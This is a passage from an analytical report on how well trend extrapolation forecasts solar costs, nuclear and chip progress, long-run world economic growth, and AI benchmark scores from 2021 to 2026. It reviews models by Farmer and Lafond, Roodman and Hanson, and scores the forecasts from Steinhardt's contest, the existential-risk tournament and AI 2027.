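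The analytics firm GlobalData forecast that solar installations would fall in 2026 for the first time since 2018 (*Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years*, pv magazine, 2026). China connected 111 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same months of 2025, when developers had rushed to finish projects before a change in electricity pricing. From such figures, Cremieux estimated a world total of 515 GW for 2026. If that estimate is right, the 772 GW predicted by a simple trend rule would be 50% too high, while the IEA's flat forecast of 600 GW would be only 17% too high.

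Following the trend did better over a longer period. Cremieux tested a method that combined the year's figures so far with a simple trend rule, using only what forecasters knew at the time. Its average error was about 21%, half that of the IEA's estimates. This is weak evidence because Cremieux is a blogger testing a self-designed rule, but the result is consistent with the IEA's long record of low projections.

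### Two rules for falling costs

Forecasting solar installations requires guesses about policy, grids and buyers. Costs have followed a more regular pattern, and forecasters often project them with one of two simple rules.

The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published the first in 1936, after noticing that aeroplanes became cheaper to make as a factory built more of them. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number ever produced cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

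cost = a × (total produced)⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants estimated from past data. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, roughly the historical figure for solar panels, a panel that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

The other rule generalizes Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Under this rule, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much of it anyone produces.

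The two rules agree when total production grows at a steady percentage. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 10.6% a year. This makes it hard to tell from past data which rule is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules' forecasts for many technologies and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. Their errors were usually in the same direction.

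Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when annual production stops growing. The world had about 2,960 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, so at a constant 600 GW a year, the total would take about five years to double. Under Wright's law, costs would fall 20% in those five years and another 20% over the following ten. Under Moore's law, at 10% a year, they would fall about 40% in the first five years.

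### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far to trust the yearly rule. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this formula, y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is that year's random shock. To forecast T years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and adds μ × T to the latest value of y. If shocks in different years are unrelated and have a standard deviation of K, the average squared error is approximately:

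K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the trend from a limited record, and it grows faster because a small error in the yearly rate adds up over time. The two terms are equal when a forecast extends as far into the future as the record goes into the past.

The test used the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household goods, DNA sequencing and several energy sources. For each one, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts as if from past dates, estimating the trend from only six years of data, and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, extending up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time about as the model predicted, once they allowed for shocks in one year tending to continue into the next. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. At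 the longest horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the data series were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but left 13 out of the test because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil and sugar. Someone forecasting in 1970 would not have known which technologies to leave out. The results therefore show how reliable cost trends were among technologies that did improve, and make trends in general look somewhat more reliable than they are.

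### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the logarithm of the cost changes by an average of −0.10 a year (μ), with a standard deviation of 0.15 (K). Over ten years the expected change in the logarithm is −1, which multiplies the cost by about 0.37, so the central forecast for 2023 is about $0.30 per watt.

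For the error band, T + T²/m is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Multiplying this by K² gives an average squared error of 0.29, and the allowance for continuing shocks raises it to 0.53. The square root is about 0.73, and two such errors either way make a 95% band. On the original scale, this means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by 4.3. The same calculation at other horizons gives, in 2013 dollars:

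| Years ahead | Central forecast per watt | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 |

By late 2023, Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly $0.15 a watt. The central forecast was about twice that price, and a no-change forecast would have been more than five times it. The actual price fell within the forecast band, but the band was wide enough to include nearly any plausible price, even one higher than in 2013.

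Forecasters had 33 years of data, enough to justify using the trend. Under the rule given earlier for random walks, they needed more than (0.15/0.10)² years, or a little over two, and roughly four if shocks continue into the next year.

### Experts and models

Governments more often use expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs and the chance of each. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past elicitations for six energy technologies with forecasts from four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, and checked both against costs in 2019.

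The models did better overall, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes across the energy sector sped up progress, which would be a structural break in a favourable direction. In their forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Experts who have been too pessimistic should give wider ranges, unless they know something the past data do not show.

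The cost of wind power also fell much faster after 2015 than experts surveyed that year had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost estimates for 2050 were half those from 2015.

Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Solar power got cheaper faster than experts expected, while nuclear power got more expensive when they expected it to improve. They would have forecast both better by giving more weight to past cost trends.

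In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used tested cost models to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (which use electricity to make hydrogen) under three scenarios for how much of each the world would build. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on them, even without counting the damage from climate change.

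This conclusion depends partly on why costs fell. If making more panels lowers their cost, a faster transition makes them cheaper sooner, but if research lowered the cost and people then bought more panels, extra production would save less. Production and costs changed together for decades, so it is hard to tell from solar data alone which explanation is right. The forecasts are also based on an assumed amount of construction, so they do not show that anyone will build that much.

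### Nuclear construction

Nuclear power and solar panels both entered use in the 1950s, and people expected both to get cheaper with experience. American reactors seemed to be getting cheaper until the mid-1960s. But construction costs then rose several-fold, and the cost of electricity from new plants doubled or tripled, according to Farmer and Lafond.

The early fall was a poor basis for a forecast. It covered only about a decade and few plants, and manufacturers had sold some of the first large ones at fixed prices that turned out to be well below cost. Utilities then ordered much bigger reactors before the earlier ones had run for long. Regulators changed safety requirements during construction, and each plant took so many years to build that its lessons came too late for the next. The British plant at Hinkley Point, which was due to open in 2023, was still unfinished in late 2026.

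### Processor speed

Single-processor speed is a harder case because it had grown rapidly and steadily for a long time before growth slowed. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, performance grew by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, then by about 23% a year until 2011, and more slowly after that. Someone who projected the earlier rate from 2003 would have expected processors to be about 66 times as fast by 2013, but they were about seven times as fast.

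The cause was heat. The power a chip uses per square millimetre is roughly proportional to the number of transistors there, the capacitance of each (its capacity to hold charge), the square of the voltage, and how many times they switch per second. When engineers shrank a transistor to 0.7 times its width, they could fit twice as many into the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor's capacitance fell to 0.7 times what it was and, as long as engineers could cut the voltage in proportion, the square of the voltage halved. Multiplying 2 × 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 gives about 1, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter.

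Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this scaling in 1974. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer cut the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Without the factor of 0.5, each generation would have used twice as much power in the same area. Manufacturers stopped raising speeds so quickly and put several processors on each chip instead. The number of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but the trend in speed that had depended on it ended.

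The slowdown in chip speeds was easier to foresee from the physics than from past speeds alone. In 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that if designers continued on the same path, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor within a few years. A forecaster who knew why speeds were rising could also have tracked voltage.

### What forecasters could have known about solar power

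By 2013, forecasters knew that solar panels had been getting cheaper for more than three decades and that production was growing quickly. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows. Panels are small, so factories get a great deal of practice making them. At 500 watts each, the 605 GW installed in 2025 would be about 1.2 billion panels, whereas the world has built fewer than 700 power reactors since the 1950s. A mistake ruins only a batch of panels, and a factory can change its process and see the result within weeks.

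These features were visible in advance, but they would not have been enough to predict how fast costs would fall. In Farmer and Lafond's data, gas cookers are also small and mass-produced, yet their cost fell by only about 1% a year, compared with 10% for solar panels. The cost of low-density polyethylene, a plastic made in large chemical plants, fell about as fast as that of panels. Small units may make a trend more dependable, but a forecaster needs past cost data to know how steep it is. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs, which can't be checked until then. The models' forecasts were lower than the experts' for technologies made in small, repeatable units and higher for the others.

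The trend also looked doubtful in the early 2000s, when panel prices moved well away from it during a shortage of purified silicon. A forecaster who treated this as the end of the trend would have been wrong. The right response was to ask whether anything prevented producers from making more silicon, and nothing did. The leakage in small transistors was different, because engineers had no similar way around it.

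Caution about current prices is more reasonable. About 90% of Chinese panel makers are losing money, according to Cremieux, and more than 70 have filed for bankruptcy since 2024. Some of today's prices are probably below cost, as they were for the early reactors, so a forecaster who extends the latest fall may be assuming that makers will keep selling at a loss.

Growth in installations has to slow eventually. Solar generation more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, to about 2,800 terawatt-hours, pv magazine reports. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* puts generation from all sources at 32,402 terawatt-hours in 2025. If solar output kept doubling every three years, it would reach that total in about eleven years. But knowing there is a ceiling did not help people forecast when growth would slow. Cremieux estimated the ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to data from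 different countries. The estimate was 6% of electricity using data up to 2015, 9% using data up to 2020 and 22% using current data, and each time the leading country was already above it.

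## World economic growth: three incompatible readings of the same past

Forecasters of the world economy disagree about what the trend is, whereas forecasters of solar power argued about how long it would last. Three forecasts of economic growth all assume that the future will resemble the past, but they rest on different readings of it. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, which suggests that it will keep growing at that rate. But over thousands of years world output has grown faster and faster, which suggests that growth will speed up again. A third reading is that growth stayed steady for long periods and jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, so another jump would fit the pattern.

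### Two per cent a year

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Some countries have grown faster, but Japan slowed once it had caught up, and others probably will too. The United Nations also expects population growth to slow. A conventional forecast is therefore that world output will eventually grow by 2.5% a year or less.

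*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the researchers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, so the answers partly reflect that choice of period.

Some economists doubt that growth is exponential even in modern times. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for this across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% fifty years later, when it has reached 200. Philippon also found that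 the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so even this less optimistic model includes past accelerations.

### Why a hyperbola reaches infinity

One equation covers both exponential growth and the kind of hyperbolic growth that seemed to fit the Royal Navy's warships:

dy/dt = s × y¹⁺ᴮ

Here the growth rate is s × yᴮ, where y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2ᴮ.

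Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and however many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 200 years. Output therefore doubles infinitely many times before a fixed date. The solution of the equation contains that date, T:

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

As time t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because it is raised to a negative power, y grows to infinity. An exponential curve also grows without limit, but it is finite at every date.

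In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, as Roodman recounts. Their curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The world now has a little over 8 billion people, and its population growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

### Roodman's fitted curve

Roodman fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks because an event such as an epidemic can delay an invention and everything that follows from it. His preferred estimate of B was 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Davidson reports that in the same model, the median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

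Roodman takes the physically impossible projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. When he added natural resources to a related model and let production deplete them, output shot upwards and then fell to zero.

The curve fits recent decades badly. A hyperbola with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 8% in 2025, but the world economy has been growing by roughly 3% a year. When Roodman predicted each observation by fitting the model only to earlier data, actual growth was faster than predicted in the first century of the industrial revolution and slower than predicted after 1960.

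The predicted date has also moved. With data up to 2000, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2031, then 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it gives 2047, still 28 years away. Another historian's output series, also ending in 2000, gives 2022. The date would keep receding like this if growth had stopped accelerating during the twentieth century. This shift is good evidence against using the hyperbola to forecast the next few decades, though it does not show that growth will never accelerate again.

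### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of steady periods. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, combined three exponential curves and fitted them to estimates of world output since two million BC. He called the three growth modes hunting, farming and industry, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison:

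| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

Industry's starting date is so late because industry takes over gradually in the model, and counts as dominant only once it contributes more than the older economy. A simpler version, which adds up four exponentials, gives a current doubling time of 15 years. Hanson's preferred model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

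If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the factors in the table, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated when it might arrive from how much the economy had grown during each earlier mode. His estimates ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on how he measured that growth. He argued that the forecast sounds fantastic, but so would a similar forecast made before farming or industry. In the abstract of his final version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. That caution is right, because the forecast of the new mode's speed rests on three transitions, and the first compares growth in two different quantities, brain size and economic output.

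Hanson tested his models using only data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred one predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simpler model's result is impressive, though Hanson already knew how the century had gone when he chose the type of model. The preferred model has done worse since. In that model, industry and the older economy contribute equally in 2020, so the overall growth rate is halfway between their two rates, and output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. By Roodman's figures, the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

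Others accept that growth jumped but doubt it will jump again. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose output estimates Hanson used, argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the great break was the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. Davidson replies that anyone who holds this view has to explain why growth jumped before but won't again. That is fair, but anyone who expects another jump also has to explain what would cause it.

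### What the old figures can support

The acceleration and growth-mode readings both depend on estimates made long after the fact. One database that Roodman used gives a margin of error for world population of 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. Income estimates are even less reliable. Roodman assumed $400 a person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled many later gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his figures show world income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. Hanson also calls the data for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias.

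Roodman tested whether such errors mattered by lowering every output figure by an amount based on its margin of error, then raising every figure in the same way. The median date for infinite output moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. But each test shifted all the figures in the same direction. Errors that made growth look too slow in one millennium and too fast in the next could matter more.

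Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, examined whether growth had been speeding up steadily before the Industrial Revolution. In the discussion below the post, Garfinkel reported fitting the hyperbolic equation to population figures up to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. It includes zero, which is consistent with steady exponential growth followed by a single industrial break, but also 0.4, at which the equation eventually reaches infinity. Garfinkel accepted that the data were too poor for the result to provide much evidence.

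One commenter argued that growth must have sped up well before industrialization. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1. Even if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, that rate would have multiplied it 100-fold over the earlier period. Standard estimates have population growing only about 40-fold in those 10,000 years, from 4 million to 170 million. This is strong evidence of some acceleration, but it does not show whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps. Garfinkel had collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that population growth jumped in several regions when intensive farming began there.

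Garfinkel also pointed out that industrial economies differ from farming economies in many ways, including energy sources, education, finance and organised research. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also probably raised population growth elsewhere after 1500, which could make a one-off boost look like part of a long acceleration. The commenter replied that the longer the list of causes, the harder it is to explain why they all changed at once. Garfinkel thought a single industrial break and a noisy hyperbola were about equally plausible. Karnofsky leans slightly towards accelerating growth in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

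Roodman was open to the idea that growth had jumped, but replied that the future need not be calmer, because a series of jumps can approach infinity too. If each of Hanson's modes is about a hundred times faster than the last and ends after a similar amount of growth, a mode that doubles output every two weeks would soon give way to one that doubles it every few hours, and then to one that doubles it every few minutes.

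### Whether the feedback could return

Davidson explains the long acceleration with a feedback loop. A new idea, such as a better plough, raises output, which feeds more people, who have more ideas. Ideas are special because everyone can use the same one. Twice as many farms and workers produce about twice as much food, or more than twice as much if they also have better ideas.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this theory by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 were in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But large regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the only cause.

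From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they got richer. This broke the loop in which more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. The break would explain why growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do nearly all the work that people do, including research, higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. That would restore the loop, even with a shrinking population.

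One objection is that a few tasks might be hard to automate and limit growth in the whole economy. Suppose AI did 90% of the work in every product for free, and all the workers moved to the remaining 10%. Output could then rise tenfold, but no further until someone automated more of the work. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold rise would take about nine years, so such a bottleneck could end explosive growth without preventing it from starting. If the hardest tasks were a larger share of the work, or automation came slowly, growth might never reach 30%. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* centers on a related question, how easily information can replace other inputs to production. His tests suggested that no such acceleration was near.

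Without AI of this kind, growth may well fall below 2%. Davidson assigns about 75% probability to theories in which new ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly too. Roodman points out, however, that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person held steady. One explanation is that a rising share of people went into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

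Steady growth is also hard to explain. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that theories of exponential growth typically need one quantity to have an exact value that detailed evidence does not support. In the equation above, growth is steady only if B is exactly zero. If B were 0.1, an economy growing by 2% a year would be growing by 2.5% after a century, and output would become infinite after five centuries. If B were −0.1, growth would fall to 1.7% after a century and keep falling. Because growth is uneven, it would be hard to tell these cases apart even with a century of data. The 2% record is therefore a reasonable guide to the next decade or two, but weak evidence about 2100.

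Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too. We can't tell which to expect from economic history alone, just as we couldn't tell from past emeralds whether emeralds are "green" or "grue". People who cite history against explosive growth are relying on the last 150 years, while those who cite it in favour are relying on the last 10,000. The commenter who argued with Garfinkel said historical extrapolation left him at "maybe, maybe not". He considered even that a large change from assuming the future will be like the recent past, and said it mostly led him to look at what was happening in technology.

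## AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2026: level, trend and acceleration forecasts scored

Many forecasts about AI have had deadlines only a year or two away, so they can be checked much sooner than a forecast of economic growth in 2100. Most concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Enough deadlines have passed to compare the accuracy of people who expected scores to stay level, people who extended a trend, and people who expected progress to speed up.

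### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best score AI systems would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters entered through the platform Hypermind, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best system in 2021 scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

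On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. But progress on recognising actions in videos was only somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on classifying images altered to fool the system was somewhat slower.

Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the professionals would have been too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 was a little over 50%, which had surprised Steinhardt because it seemed too high. Minerva reached that level three years early.

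Forecasters had hardly any trend to extend on MATH. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that only two models had results on it at the time, and suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On the language test LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Other benchmarks would have been a sensible reference class, although the commenter chose LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result.

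Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without the limit. The MATH score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

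In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June. For MATH, he listed ways researchers might raise the score, such as larger models and better prompts, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The score rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. On Hypermind, the median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% he thought researchers could get by combining two existing methods.

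Steinhardt was partly right by luck, because he had forgotten that new models would train on more data. Two forecasts are also a small sample. Still, with so short a record, asking what could raise the score was more useful than looking at past scores. What could raise it also depended on the rules, which did not allow calculators. GPT-4 reached 84.3% soon after the deadline when researchers let it run code.

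### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the institute's 2025 account. (An earlier summary gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, including questions about the chance of human extinction, with horizons from two years to the end of the century.

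Participants revised their forecasts in four stages while trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that it paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts, because in 2022 it could not reward accuracy on questions about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views.

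By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the Olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
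|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035. Multiplying the probabilities of the four outcomes, as if they were independent, makes the combined result about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that, because fast progress in AI generally would make all four outcomes more likely. The experts also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

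Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Plants were already capturing roughly 0.01 million tonnes in 2022, so a no-change forecast would have been right.

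The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about these two climate technologies. Over all 38 questions the groups did about equally well.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that moved slowly along a trend. The AI questions were different, so the no-change rule's good average performance is a poor reason to use it for AI.

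People also need to know the present level to predict that it will continue. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 had already cost $63 million to train, according to a leak mentioned in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, during the tournament, but had not told the public. One participant declined to answer the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's results early.

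Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who worried about AI more than most, wrote that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because to someone who followed AI through headlines, people seemed to have been overstating it for 75 years. Their suspicion followed the "not this year" rule that worked for fusion, and it had the same weakness. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, so the experts' better forecasts may not show what machine learning specialists would have said.

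### Why scores stay flat and then jump

A reviewer who collected such misses could conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to this conclusion, listing surprises from 2021 to 2024 as a consistent pattern. Its most striking example appears to be ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people. The best general-purpose language models scored 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024, so many people expected real progress to take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose faster, from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% that September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

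Such jumps can happen even when a system's underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose all the problems in a test are about equally hard, and a system's odds of solving each one rise tenfold every year, starting at 1:1,000. Its yearly scores will be about 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. A no-change forecast is nearly right at the start and end but badly wrong in the middle. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would also fail, since it would predict about 2% for the following year instead of 9%.

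This explains only part of what happened on MATH, because progress was also uneven when measured in odds. The odds of a correct answer implied by the scores rose almost 14-fold in the year Minerva came out, but only a little more than twofold in the next.

Combining many tests of different difficulty gives a smoother record. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which has arbitrary units. The top score was 154 in November 2025 and had recently been growing by about 15.5 points a year. That trend implied about 166 by early September 2026, when Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the new leader at 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so extrapolating from the whole record would have given too low a forecast.

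METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which has no maximum score. The horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. From there, doubling every seven months would have taken the record to 6.5 hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would have taken it to about 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month. This comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%.

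The table sets the two rules beside the outcomes. For the time horizon, the trend is the four-month doubling:

| Quantity | Period | No change | Recent trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide captured from air | 2022 to 2024 | About 0.01 Mt | Not calculated | 0.01 Mt |
| MATH score | August 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% | Too few results | 50.3% |
| First ARC-AGI score | Mid-2024 to December 2024 | 5% | About 6% | 75.7% |
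| Time horizon | August 2025 to February 2026 | 3.6 hours | 10 hours | About 12 hours |
| Epoch's index | November 2025 to September 2026 | 154 | 166 | 167 |

Assuming no change gave the best forecasts for carbon capture, and extending the recent trend gave the best forecasts for the two broad measures of AI ability. Neither method worked for individual tests that AI systems had barely begun to solve.

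Even people who know the trend can set their forecasts too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews two of its author's forecasts. The first, made in mid-January, was for the time horizon at the end of the year, and by early March it already seemed clearly too conservative. The second was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That seemed wrong too after news of dozens of AI-proved theorems, but on a closer look the outcome was more ambiguous.

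The time horizon is now of little use for scoring forecasts. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", but it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The measure is also narrow, since a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks and may do worse on work that can't be scored automatically.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

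Extending a trend assumes a constant rate, but some forecasters expected the rate to rise. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the company has a system that outperforms its best programmers, and by the end of that year it has systems far beyond human ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a yearly survey that helps track the view behind this scenario, that automating AI research will lead to a surge in what AI can do.

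In one of the models behind the scenario, each doubling of the time horizon could take 10% less time than the one before. Like the hyperbola fitted to world output, this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, that date is 40 months away.

Steady growth and this kind of acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, a horizon that doubles every four months is eight times as long, and one whose doublings shorten in this way is between ten and eleven times as long. METR's margins of error are wider than that gap, so the measurements so far fit both steady doubling and the early part of an acceleration.

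*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but those leave more room for generous grading. One clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The forecast was a top score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score that August was about 75%. The shortfall is hard to interpret because an OpenAI audit later found that many of the problems models often failed had tests that rejected correct answers.

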